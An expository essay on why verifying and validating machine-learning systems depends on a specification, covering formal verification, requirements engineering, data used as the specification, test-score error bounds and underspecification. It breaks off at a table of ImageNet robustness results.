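# Why verifying and validating machine learning depends on a specification, and how this differs between supervised, unsupervised, semi-supervised and reinforcement learning

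## What does it mean for a system to be correct?

Engineers use verification and validation to decide whether a system deserves trust. Verification is checking that a system meets its specification, a statement of what the system must do that people can judge its behaviour against. Validation is checking that the system, or its specification, serves the need that led people to build it. Both are harder in machine learning, where a program's behaviour comes from data rather than from instructions that a programmer wrote. People mostly use machine learning for tasks that nobody can specify in full, such as recognising a pedestrian in a photograph. How much that matters depends on what "correct" means, which is easier to work out for ordinary software.

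In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed the difference between verification and validation as two questions. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* gives them as "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation. The IEEE standard (2004) makes much the same distinction. Verification checks whether the products of a development activity conform to the requirements of that activity, and validation checks whether the software satisfies its intended use. A system can pass verification and fail validation, like the hospital that the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) imagines in *The Limits of Correctness*, which has nothing wrong with its beams or operating room but stands in the middle of the woods, where no patient can reach it.

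Specifications differ in how precise and how complete they are. A formal specification is written in mathematics or logic and is precise enough for a machine to check. A partial specification states some required properties and leaves the rest open. Both are meant to capture the intended behaviour, which is what the people concerned want from the system, whether or not anyone has written it down.

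### What a verifier works on

Formal verification is the strictest form of checking because it covers every run of a system, not only the runs somebody tried. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes it as a procedure with three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of the environment, and a property Φ. The verifier returns YES if S satisfies Φ when it runs in E, and NO otherwise. A NO usually comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates Φ. Some tools also provide a proof with a YES.

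Their example is a self-driving car that must keep a minimum distance from every other object while it moves. Φ requires the distance to the nearest object to be at least d at every moment of motion. S describes the car and its controller, and E describes how everything else on the road can behave. The answer depends on E as much as on S. If E contains only traffic that never brakes, a YES is easy to get but doesn't show that the car keeps its distance when traffic brakes.

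Engineers who do not know the surroundings exactly often choose an E that includes more behaviour than can really occur. A YES then also holds for the real road, because the real road is among the cases the proof covers. However, a NO may rest on a counterexample that could never happen. For a car in rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues expect so many of these spurious reports that the process becomes useless in practice.

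### The sorting example

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, a paper on whether specifications capture what their writers meant, use this case to show how a proof can go through and establish almost nothing. The specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. In symbols, if the output list is y, then

Φ₁: for all positions i < j in y, yᵢ ≤ yⱼ.

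A program that ignores its input and returns the empty list satisfies Φ₁ for every input, because an empty list has no pair of positions i < j that could be out of order. The verifier therefore correctly returns YES.

The missing clause is that the output must contain the same items as the input. If the input list is x, the clause reads

Φ₂: every value v occurs in y exactly as many times as it occurs in x.

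The same program fails when the property is Φ₁ and Φ₂ together. The input [3, 1, 2] is a counterexample because 3 occurs once in the input and not at all in the output. The program passes only when the input is empty.

Even in this small case, the extra clause must be written carefully. If it required only that the output have the same length as the input, a program that returns [0, 0, 0] for [3, 1, 2] would pass. If it required that both lists contain the same set of values, a program could turn [2, 2, 1] into [1, 2] and lose an item. If the writer put < for ≤ in Φ₁, no program could meet the specification, since an input such as [2, 2] would have no acceptable output. A proof against the faulty clause cannot reveal these mistakes, because the verifier receives only the specification, not what the writer intended. The test set that Amster and colleagues use for the language Dafny contains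 182 deliberate mismatches between a requirement and a specification, all designed so that the program still passes verification.

### Correctness as a relation

The answer in the sorting example differed between YES and NO because the specification changed, while the program stayed the same. Correctness is therefore a relation between a program and a specification, just as "taller" is a relation between two people. To call a program correct, we need to say which specification it meets.

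Every program meets a specification that is logically equivalent to TRUE, a condition that nothing can violate, and no program meets a specification that is a contradiction. Ladkin (2019) observes in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, that the proof for TRUE takes one inference.

Smith proposed that computer scientists replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency", since a proof shows only that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, are compatible. He gives the example of a program that factors a number C. The specification requires numbers A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets it, enters 14 expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The programmer then adds a requirement that neither A nor B equal 1, but the next version returns −1 and −14, which also satisfies the specification. Allowing only positive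 whole numbers would rule this out, but 7 would then have no permissible answer, so the specification would need another clause for primes. Smith adds that when a proof attempt fails, there is no more reason to believe the specification than to believe the program. In practice, people adjust both until the two are consistent.

Even a crash is a failure only relative to a specification, because some programs ought to crash. Engineers may want a controller that detects corrupted memory to halt at once rather than carry on with bad numbers, and someone testing crash-reporting software needs a program that crashes on cue. Crashes can seem wrong under any specification because almost everybody wants almost every program to avoid crashing or reading outside its own memory, so people leave these requirements unstated. This generic specification is useful because a tool can search for violations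 without knowing what the program is for. But it covers little of what people want from a particular program, and the program that returns the empty list can satisfy it by never crashing or misusing memory.

Unstated requirements go far beyond not crashing. Smith asks his readers to write a contract for a refrigerator: an internal temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, power use of no more than 200 watts, half a cubic metre of space, and a manufacturing cost under 100 dollars. A cold plastic bag might meet all these terms, and so might a refrigerator that flings projectiles when someone opens the door. The contract is also too strict, because an unplugged refrigerator violates the temperature clause even though no one would blame the manufacturer. People can work with such contracts because both sides use common sense to interpret them, but a verifier has only the written clauses to work from.

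Every test contains a specification, even when programmers work without a specification document, as they often do. A tester who runs the sorting program on [3, 1, 2] and expects [1, 2, 3] has stated what the program must do for that input. A thousand tests do this for a thousand inputs but leave the required output for every other input unspecified, so a program that stores the thousand expected answers in a table passes them all.

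The expected answers come from an oracle, which is whatever supplies the right answer for a given input. The oracle for sorting can be an older program that everyone trusts, while for a photograph it is usually a person. The reply to the objection is a little weaker here, since a person who rejects an output may have had no statement in mind beforehand. Her verdict begins to serve as a specification once somebody records it and requires the next version of the program to match it.

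### Where validation fits

Verification is relative to a specification by definition, but validation is different because a need exists before anyone describes it. People can find that a system fails them without consulting any document. According to Smith, programs mostly come into use because they have worked reliably enough, for long enough, in the place where people want them, and a proof is at best added insurance.

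Measuring how well a system serves its users also depends on a specification. Suppose the maker of a watch that detects falls wants to report how well it serves the people who wear it. The maker has to decide what counts as a fall, how soon the alarm must follow, and which wearers to include. Those decisions form a criterion, which then acts as a specification and can likewise fail to capture what the wearers need. If the measure is the share of real falls that set off an alarm, a watch that calls an ambulance every minute gets a perfect score, even though nearly all of its calls are false alarms.

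No proof can show that a correctness criterion captures what people need. De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) open their critique of program verification with a question from the logician J. Barkley Rosser, who asks how one can show that a precise definition of correctness is the same as the vague intuitive feeling it is supposed to match. A proof would need mathematical objects on both sides, and an intuitive feeling is not a mathematical object. People can, however, try the definition on cases and see whether the results surprise them, as 1 × 14 surprised Smith's programmer.

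Machine learning also uses the word "validation" more narrowly. A validation set is data that developers hold back from training in order to compare candidate models. A good score on it shows that a model agrees with the answers attached to the held-back examples. It doesn't show that those examples, or the task itself, match anybody's need, so in Boehm's terms this check is closer to verification, with the examples as the specification.

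### Requirements, specifications and the world

A specification can be precise and free of slips and still fail its purpose, because the purpose usually lies outside the machine. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson built a scheme around this in the 1990s. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) defines a requirement as a desired relationship among things in the world. In this scheme, a specification describes how the machine behaves at its interface with the world, which is a narrower sense of the word than the one above. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) calls it a restricted form of requirement that gives the implementer enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about its surroundings.

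What joins the two is a set of domain assumptions, properties that the world has whatever the machine does. University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary that follows a 1997 paper by Zave and Jackson, separates them by grammatical mood: domain assumptions describe how things are, while requirements and specifications describe how somebody wants them to be. The scheme's central condition, which Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, call the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula, is

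D, S ⊢ R.

The domain assumptions D and the specification S must together imply the requirement R. (The S here is a specification, whereas in the scheme of Seshia and colleagues it is the system.)

Jackson and Zave use the example of a zoo turnstile. The zoo wants every entry to be paid for in advance, but payments and entries need not alternate, since a teacher may pay for a whole class first. The requirement is therefore that the number of entries e never exceeds the number of coins c. The software cannot implement this directly because it receives no signal when a visitor enters and cannot make anyone insert a coin. It can only count coins and pushes on the barrier, and lock or unlock the barrier.

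The specification relies on two assumptions about the domain. The first is that pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, so e ≤ p, where p is the number of pushes. The second is that nobody can push a locked barrier. A workable specification is to keep the barrier locked whenever p = c. The machine has time to lock it because the next visitor cannot push until the last one has gone through. Pushes therefore never exceed coins, so e ≤ p ≤ c, as the zoo wanted.

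The argument is sound, but it depends on the zoo having a fence that keeps visitors out. Godfrey and colleagues describe a similar turnstile at a city park, where the designer has to assume that the fence is too high to jump and too deep to burrow under, that the power stays on, and that the coin box never fills up. If visitors climb over the fence, the system fails its requirement even though the software meets its specification.

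*Gathering Requirements*, a set of teaching slides from Carnegie Mellon University, uses Lufthansa Flight 2904 as a real example of the same failure. The requirement was that reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing, should be available if and only if the plane is on the ground. The software could not detect this directly, so it enabled reverse thrust if sensors registered 6.3 tons of weight on each landing gear, or wheels turning faster than 72 knots. That day the runway was wet, and the wheels failed to turn although the plane was down. The software overrode the pilot, and the plane left the runway. The program met its specification, but the assumption that wheels turn whenever a plane is on the ground was false.

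According to a 2007 investigation by the US National Research Council, cited in the same slides, bugs in code caused only 3% of fatal software accidents, and most failures came from poorly understood requirements or usability problems. The figure is old and second-hand, but it fits the scheme, in which code is one of several possible sources of failure.

### Proofs about models

On 5 October 1960 the American missile-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated a large Soviet attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals back to earth. The people on duty doubted the alarm, partly because the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York, and no counter-attack followed.

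Smith opens with this episode because, as he reads it, the program was correct in terms of its model, but the model left out the moon. He describes a model as sitting between the program and the world, keeping some features of the world and discarding the rest. Logic provides an exact theory of how programs and specifications relate to the model, but nobody has a comparable theory of how the model relates to the world. Since the program and its specification both draw on the same model, a proof that they agree would not have revealed that the moon was missing. Simulation has the same limit because it also relies on the model.

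Smith still sees value in attempting a proof, because it makes people spell out their model, and they often find errors as they do. Later writers on software safety have repeated his claim about what the finished proof covers. The blogger egdaylight, who writes on the history of computing, pairs Smith's paper with a line by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

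In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer drew the harsher conclusion that verification as a general and completely reliable guarantee of performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". He argued that deduction is suited to algorithms, which are logical structures, but not to programs, which are causal models of those structures. The idea is that a program running on a computer is a physical process, and no deduction can guarantee what a physical process will do.

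Computer scientists answered Fetzer angrily. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, protested that he had misrepresented the field, which had never aimed to provide an absolute guarantee. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, traced proofs of small programs back to Alan Turing in 1948 and to John von Neumann. Ladkin's one-step proof that a program meets the specification TRUE was also a reply to Fetzer. Ladkin argued that verifying programs is possible if even one program that runs on hardware provably meets a specification. This refutes the claim that program verification cannot exist, but it is a weaker reply to the claim about guaranteed performance, because TRUE guarantees no performance.

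The two sides disagree about less than their tone suggests. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, points out that programmers ordinarily assume the machine executes their language correctly, and do not plan for compiler faults or melted components. People who verify a security design typically assume that nobody can break the encryption. Paulson says each assumption needs to be addressed somehow, though not always by proof. These are domain assumptions of the same kind as the height of the fence. Fetzer is right that deduction cannot establish them. It is still worth proving that the program behaves as specified if they hold, and an engineer can use the theorem to identify which parts of the physical world to inspect.

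Undecidability is a different limit. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function the program computes has a given property, unless all such functions have that property or none do. This limits what a general checking procedure can do even with a perfect specification, whereas the empty-list program passed because its specification was imperfect.

### The four kinds of learning

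A trained program, like a hand-written one, is correct if it meets its specification. Learned systems differ from one another in what they learn their behaviour from.

- In supervised learning, an algorithm fits a model to examples that each carry the right answer, called a label, so that the model can predict the answer for new cases.
- In unsupervised learning, the examples carry no labels, and the algorithm looks for structure in them, such as groups of similar items.
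- In semi-supervised learning, a small number of examples carry labels and a larger number do not, and the algorithm uses both.
- In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment step by step and adjusts its choices to increase the total of the numbers, called rewards, that it receives.

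## What takes the place of a specification when a system learns its behaviour?

In all four kinds of learning, people supply examples or a score instead of a full statement of the required behaviour, usually because nobody can write one. Seshia and colleagues illustrate the problem by asking what the specification would be for the part of a self-driving car that distinguishes humans from other objects.

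### Looking for a formula

Suppose an engineer tries to write a specification for recognising pedestrians. The module receives a photograph x, which is a grid of numbers recording the colour of each pixel, and returns an answer y. The specification would have the form

Φ(x, y): y = "pedestrian" if and only if P(x),

where P is a condition on the numbers. It is easy to say in English that P(x) means "x shows a person on foot", but a verifier cannot evaluate that phrase on a grid of numbers. The engineer might try an upright shape with a head and two legs. That would leave out a woman in a long coat and a child half hidden by a parked car, and it would let in a shop-window dummy. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, mention pedestrians young and old, with bags and umbrellas, and conclude that it is difficult to define the function without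 ambiguity. Smith's factoring program also needed one extra clause after another, but mathematicians know the definition of a factor and can finish the list. Nobody knows how to finish the list for pedestrians.

In Jackson and Zave's scheme, the requirement is about people in the road, while the machine has access only to pixels. The turnstile's designer could connect pushes to entries with a short assumption about the barrier, but the module's designer would need an assumption that connects patterns of pixels to people, which nobody can state.

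If someone did find P, and a computer could evaluate it quickly, there would be no need to train anything, because the computer could apply P to each photograph and report the result. When a question has only two possible answers, a checker that always accepts the right one and rejects the wrong one already solves the task, since a program can submit "pedestrian" and see whether the checker accepts it. Factoring is different, because multiplying two numbers to check an answer is much easier than finding them.

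Kästner (2025) argues in the textbook *Machine Learning in Production* that developers use machine learning "precisely because" they do not know how to specify and implement certain functions. He compares a function that computes tax deductions with one that transcribes speech. The description of the tax function cites a section of the US tax code, which a programmer can implement and a tester can consult. The transcription function is described as returning the text spoken in an audio file, which makes its purpose clear but does not settle whether to write down every "um" or how many misheard words are too many.

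In *RE for AI* (2021), Berry, a requirements engineer at the University of Waterloo, reports that AI specialists shrugged when he asked them how to write a specification for judging whether an AI performs its task correctly. Seshia and colleagues suggest that writing one may be impossible for tasks that involve a version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human. For a car with a learned component, they would rather specify the whole car than the component.

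People can still judge individual cases. Someone who cannot define "pedestrian" can point to one, and so can act as an oracle. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) uses this ability to write the ideal requirement as

F̂(x) = F(x) for every input x,

where F̂ is the function that the network computes and F models perfect human perception. The formula is short only because F stands for a vast number of judgements that nobody has made yet. There are too many possible photographs, and human labels cost too much, to check them all.

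The paper therefore substitutes a weaker test. Given a finite set of correctly labelled inputs, a new input passes if it is close enough to one of them and the network gives both the same label. A photograph unlike any in the set cannot pass, whatever label the network gives it. Closeness should match human perception, but in practice testers use a numerical distance, because an exact measure of similarity would be as hard to build as the classifier itself.

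### Learned systems that do have a specification

Some learned systems have full specifications. Kästner's example of ordinary software with a precise specification is a program that computes the date after a given date. A developer could train a network to do the same, and a wrong date would still be a bug, because the rules of the calendar determine every answer. Engineers also train networks to reproduce existing functions in a smaller or faster program, and they can compare the network with the original. For example, the networks in ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, replace a very large table.

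Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, describe a tool that can express this comparison. One of their examples concerns two networks, f and g, that each take five numbers between 0 and 1. The specification requires

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ for every x in [0, 1]⁵,

with δ set to 0.125. If engineers already trust g and want to replace it with f, this specification covers every valid input.

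Even if f stays within the tolerance δ of g, it can lead to a different decision. Suppose g scores two manoeuvres at 0.60 and 0.50, and the aircraft follows the higher score. If f scores them at 0.50 and 0.60, each score is within 0.125 of the original, but the aircraft now chooses the other manoeuvre. A specification for this use would also have to require that f and g rank the manoeuvres in the same order. If g is a table, it gives answers only at its own entries, so engineers must decide what should happen between them. A perfect copy would also reproduce any mistakes in the original.

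Kästner's "precisely because" is therefore too strong for machine learning in general, but it fits the tasks people most often use learning for. Alberti and colleagues say that specifying what a model should compute from inputs such as images or text is often impractical, "if not impossible".

### Three checks on a spam filter

Asking whether a learned system works can mean three different things:

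- whether the training code implements the learning algorithm;
- whether the trained model does well on the training objective, the quantity that the algorithm is meant to minimise or maximise;
- whether that objective captures the intended behaviour.

Consider a simple spam filter. It gives every word j a weight wⱼ and adds up the weights of the words in a message to get a total s. It then reports the probability that the message is spam as

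p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

The training objective is the average penalty over n labelled messages. The penalty is −ln p for a spam message and −ln(1 − p) for a genuine one, so a confident mistake costs the most. To reduce the average, the algorithm repeatedly changes each weight by the rule

wⱼ ← wⱼ − η · (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢⱼ.

Here yᵢ is 1 if message i is spam and 0 if it is genuine, xᵢⱼ is 1 if message i contains word j and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size.

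This rule is a complete specification for the training code, and a programmer can test the code against it by hand. For example, the training data could be one genuine message containing only "meeting" and one spam message containing only "winner". If all weights start at 0, both messages get p = 0.5. With η = 1, one step should then move the weight of "meeting" to −0.25 and the weight of "winner" to +0.25.

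Suppose the programmer wrote a loop that stops one word short of the end of the vocabulary. "Winner" is last alphabetically in this example, so its weight stays at 0 and the test exposes the mistake. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a single stuck weight would barely affect the filter's overall results, so the developers might never notice it. Kästner observes that machine learning libraries have specifications, and that their developers test them mostly like traditional software.

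Even if the code is correct, the trained filter may fit its objective poorly. Suppose spammers start sending their text as pictures. The filter reads only typed words, so a picture with no typed text gets s = 0 and p = 0.5, whether it shows a fake prize or somebody's holiday. Each such message adds a penalty of ln 2, about 0.69, and no choice of weights can reduce it. The code still follows the update rule exactly, so the developers need a different kind of model that can read pictures.

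A filter can also have the opposite problem, doing well on the messages it trained on and badly on new ones. Developers check for this by testing the filter on messages they held back from training, but they can get that test wrong too. Kästner gives an example with 200 data points, each consisting of 10,000 random numbers and a random label. There is nothing to learn, so a model should be right about half the time. But the developer picks the 25 columns of numbers that best match the labels before separating the test data from the training data. The model scores 76% on the test because the test labels influenced the choice of columns.

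A spam filter can do well on its training objective and still not do what people want. Suppose filter A handles 1,000 messages and lets ten advertisements through. Filter B, given the same messages, stops every advertisement but blocks eight genuine messages, including a job offer. B makes fewer mistakes, but most people would rather have A. The training objective doesn't reflect that preference, because it penalises equally confident mistakes equally, whether the filter blocks a genuine message or misses an advertisement. If the developers instead count a blocked genuine message as twenty times worse than a missed advertisement, A's total penalty is 10 and B's is 160. By choosing that weighting, they have written part of a specification.

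The labels can also differ from what people want. If users create them by pressing a "report spam" button, some will press it to get rid of newsletters they signed up for. A filter that matches those labels perfectly will block newsletters that other people want to read.

Some models built to detect Covid-19 learned to distinguish adults from children instead, according to *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023). This can happen when most of the scans without Covid-19 come from children, because age then predicts the label.

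Kästner also describes models for cancer prognosis that used the scanner's identification number, which appeared in every image. Hospitals use mobile scanners for patients too ill to move, so scans from those machines were more likely to show cancer. Kästner argues that using the number may be acceptable if the hospital will still have it when it uses the model, and does not want the model to replace the judgement about which scanner to use. The same model with the same score can therefore be acceptable in one hospital but not in another.

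If someone complains that the filter blocked a job offer, developers might need to repair a loop, try a different model or change the objective. A proof that the code follows the update rule would exclude only the faulty loop.

### Data as the specification

Kuwajima and colleagues want to fit learned models into ordinary safety engineering, where a team writes requirements, designs a system, and then verifies it. They propose treating the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as the design specification. Developers usually collect one pool of data and split it at random. Under this proposal, they would first decide what the test data must contain, agree on it with the other party to the contract, and then build training data to meet it.

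One example is a model that tells pedestrians from vehicles. The specification says that 40% of the test data should come from fine days, 30% from fine nights, 20% from rainy days and 10% from rainy nights. It also sets a required result for each condition. On a fine day the model must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles, because there are many pedestrians about and they take priority. On a fine night it must recognise 85% of both. Engineers cannot choose the model's internal numbers by hand, but they can find the cases it handles badly and add similar training data.

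This gives a customer and a supplier something definite to agree on and to compare later with actual driving. If rainy nights make up 30% of driving instead of 10%, the engineers know that their specification no longer describes the conditions in which the car operates.

The proposal does not deal well with anything its categories leave out. Kuwajima and colleagues cite a catalogue of computer vision hazards with 1,469 entries, and just twenty yes-or-no conditions can combine in more than a million ways. Within each category, "90% of pedestrians" means 90% of what the people labelling the photographs called pedestrians. To address this, *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* proposes an agreed benchmark for concepts such as "pedestrian", which developers could use to find gaps in their data.

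Test data also cannot show whether a tiny change to a photograph would alter the model's answer, so Kuwajima and colleagues add separate checks for that. They examined 366 quantities that an international standard uses to measure software quality and found that some cannot be measured for learned models. For example, engineers cannot count incorrect functions if they cannot say whether detecting a pedestrian with an umbrella is a separate function.

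Engineers normally give the whole requirements document to the people who build the system, but a developer who has all the test photographs and their labels could simply store the answers, as with the sorting tests. Kästner warns that even repeated testing on the same data makes the results less reliable, because developers keep the changes that happen to suit that data. A customer could share the required conditions and percentages but keep the photographs secret. The written conditions would then serve as the requirements specification, and the photographs would be a sample for checking whether the system meets it.

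Researchers have not yet settled on a way to write such conditions. Heyn, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, call specifying data requirements a continuing challenge and propose deriving the requirements from a causal model of the task. *From Failure to Alignment A Requirements Engineering Framework for Machine Learning* (2026) also reports that the field still needs a systematic process for modelling requirements.

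### The model as the specification

Kästner treats the specification as something learning produces, since the learned model can itself count as one. He compares machine learning to the work of a requirements engineer, who interviews people and infers from their answers what a system should do. A learning algorithm likewise infers rules from examples. Turning the model into a running program is usually straightforward, so evaluating it is mainly a matter of validation, which means checking whether it fits the problem. In his lecture slides, *Model Quality 1*, Kästner calls the idea that machine learning is requirements engineering his "pet theory".

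The comparison explains why developers expect a model to make some mistakes and ask whether it is good enough for its use, whereas they would reject a tax program for one wrong answer. It also explains why they worry about unrepresentative data, which causes the same problem as interviewing only managers when gathering requirements.

However, if the model is the specification, then the program that runs it is correct almost automatically. A filter that blocks every message meets the specification "do what this filter does", which is hardly more informative than Ladkin's specification TRUE. Kästner's view avoids being trivial only because he relies entirely on validation. He acknowledges that this is difficult, because people can read a requirements document and object to a sentence in it, but they usually cannot read a neural network that way.

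Kästner's use of "validation" also covers two activities. Counting how often a model agrees with labelled examples, such as those in a validation set, is closer to verification, and Kästner acknowledges that such examples could be seen as partial specifications. Deciding whether those examples represent the patients in a particular hospital, and whether 90% agreement is enough for them, is validation. Kuwajima's proposal to specify in advance what the examples should contain makes the count easier to interpret, while Kästner's is a better guide to the validation decision. The two proposals are compatible if the data serve as a partial specification and people still judge whether the model meets the need.

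*Machine Learning with Requirements* points out that developers often know some requirements before they collect any data. These may be missing from both the test data and the model, but developers can write them down separately. For the spam filter, one requirement might be that it never blocks a message from an address the user has saved. This specification is partial but exact, so a single violation is a bug even if the filter is right 99% of the time.

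*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes using a second network, called a specification network, where nobody can write the formula. An engineer could require that whenever a trusted network detects a pedestrian, the car's own network does so too. The paper suggests that regulators, or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV, might supply the trusted networks. This gives a verifier a precise property to check, but a proof shows only that the two networks agree. If both were trained on photographs with no wheelchair users, both may miss a person in a wheelchair. Somebody still has to establish that the trusted network is trustworthy.

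### What each kind of learning supplies

In supervised learning, the labelled examples serve as the specification. In unsupervised learning, the specification is a criterion for structure, such as how close together the members of each group should be. Semi-supervised learning relies on a few labels and an assumption about how the unlabelled examples relate to them. Reinforcement learning uses the reward the designers choose.

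## What does a test score establish about a supervised model?

Suppose a model labels 9,500 of 10,000 held-back photographs correctly. The developers can use this score to estimate how often the model will be wrong on new photographs that people haven't already labelled. They can also calculate a margin of error for the estimate, as long as the new photographs come from the same source as the held-back ones and the developers have decided what counts as wrong.

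### From a score to an expected loss

The source is called the data distribution, D. It is an assumed random process that produces pairs of an input x and a label y. A loss function ℓ gives a number for how bad the answer f(x) is when the label is y. In the simplest case the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected loss of a model f is its average loss over everything D could produce:

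R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from D.

With the simple loss, R(f) is the probability that the model gets the next example wrong. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, note that nobody can compute it directly, because D is usually unknown. Developers estimate it from n test examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

If the examples are independent draws from D and played no part in building f, the expected loss on each one is R(f), and so is the expected value of R̂(f). Test data can therefore provide evidence that f meets a specification such as "R(f) is at most 5%". This specification covers more than the test cases, so a program that has only memorised the test answers fails it if D produces many other cases.

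Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a single test score can stray. For losses between 0 and 1,

P(|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

To derive the bound, let Zᵢ be the loss on example i minus R(f), and pick any λ > 0. The test overestimates the loss by at least ε exactly when e^(λΣZᵢ) is at least e^(λnε). A positive random quantity with mean m is at least v with probability at most m/v, so the probability of such an overestimate is at most e^(−λnε) times the mean of e^(λΣZᵢ). Because the examples are independent, that mean splits into n factors. Each factor is at most e^(λ²/8), since Zᵢ has mean zero and a range of length 1. The bound is therefore e^(−λnε + nλ²/8), which is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). The same bound holds for underestimates, and adding the two gives the factor of 2.

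Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives

ε = √(ln 40 / 2n).

For n = 10,000 this is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. The model that scored 95% therefore has a true accuracy between about 93.6% and 96.4%, at 95% confidence. This confidence level means that if many teams each drew a fresh test set, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true value.

The formula does not include the model's size, so the margin is the same for a small spam filter and a network with billions of weights. The margin shrinks slowly as the test set grows, and reaching 0.14 points would take a million examples. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it holds for every possible error rate. For a model with an error rate of about 5%, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.4 points.

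Comparing several models on one test set widens the margin. If developers choose 1,000 models before testing and want all 1,000 scores to be accurate at once, the 2 in the inequality becomes 2,000 and the margin grows from 1.4 points to 2.3. This correction doesn't cover adjusting a model after seeing its test results, which Kästner warns against.

An expected loss is also an average, so it doesn't show which inputs the model gets wrong. For some networks, a proof can determine this for every input in a stated region, as the next section explains.

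### Failures too rare to test for

When a system passes every test, a simpler calculation gives a much tighter limit. If it fails on each case with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and using ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, a model that handles 3,000 test cases without a failure has a failure rate below about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. A single failure in those cases would raise the limit to about 0.16%. With no failures, Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser limit of about 2.2%.

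A failure rate of 0.1% is far too high for an aircraft's controls. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before it fails, so engineers testing one copy would expect to wait 1,141,550 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would expect to wait 114 years. By the rule of three, even the easier target of one failure in a billion hours requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one copy.

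Systems that receive infrequent inputs are easier to test. Butler and Finelli estimate that the test for the ten-hour target would take 1.32 years for a system that needs to act only once a day, if a tester can check each case in a tenth of a second. But a flight control system takes at least ten inputs a second, so its permitted failure rate is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The tester also has to know whether each answer is right, which for a model that interprets photographs usually means paying a person to look at each one.

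Engineers have tried to avoid the problem by building three versions of a program and taking a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more fail together about three times in 10¹² runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran them on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli add that for very reliable systems, checking independence takes as long as the test that the multiple versions were meant to avoid.

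### When the test data come from the wrong place

Both bounds take the distribution, the loss and the labels as given. Developers choose all three, and a larger test set cannot correct a bad choice.

The Covid-19 models that learned to tell children from adults show how test data can come from the wrong distribution. If the test scans are drawn at random from the same pool of infected adults and healthy children as the training scans, a model that detects age scores highly on them. The score accurately estimates the expected loss on that mixture, but in a ward full of adults, the same model would report Covid-19 for nearly everybody.

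This is distribution shift, a difference between where the test data came from and where people use the model. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites another case, in which a model for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The doctors might have based that judgement on information missing from the photograph. A model that ignored the ink could therefore have scored worse on the test, even though it would have been more useful to a doctor who had not yet made a diagnosis.

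### Models with the same score

The paper by D'Amour and colleagues is mostly about a different failure, which can occur even when a good model would get the best possible score. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. The test can't distinguish between these models, so arbitrary details of training determine which one the developers get.

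Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is now the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.2 a day both with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and with β = 1.2 and D = 1. The two settings fit the early weeks equally well, but at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected at once under the first and about 1.5% under the second.

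D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in image recognition. They trained 50 copies of a network called ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. They also made 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, which differed in the seed and starting weights of the final stage of training. They tested all the copies on ordinary ImageNet photographs, heavily corrupted versions of those photographs, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

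| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
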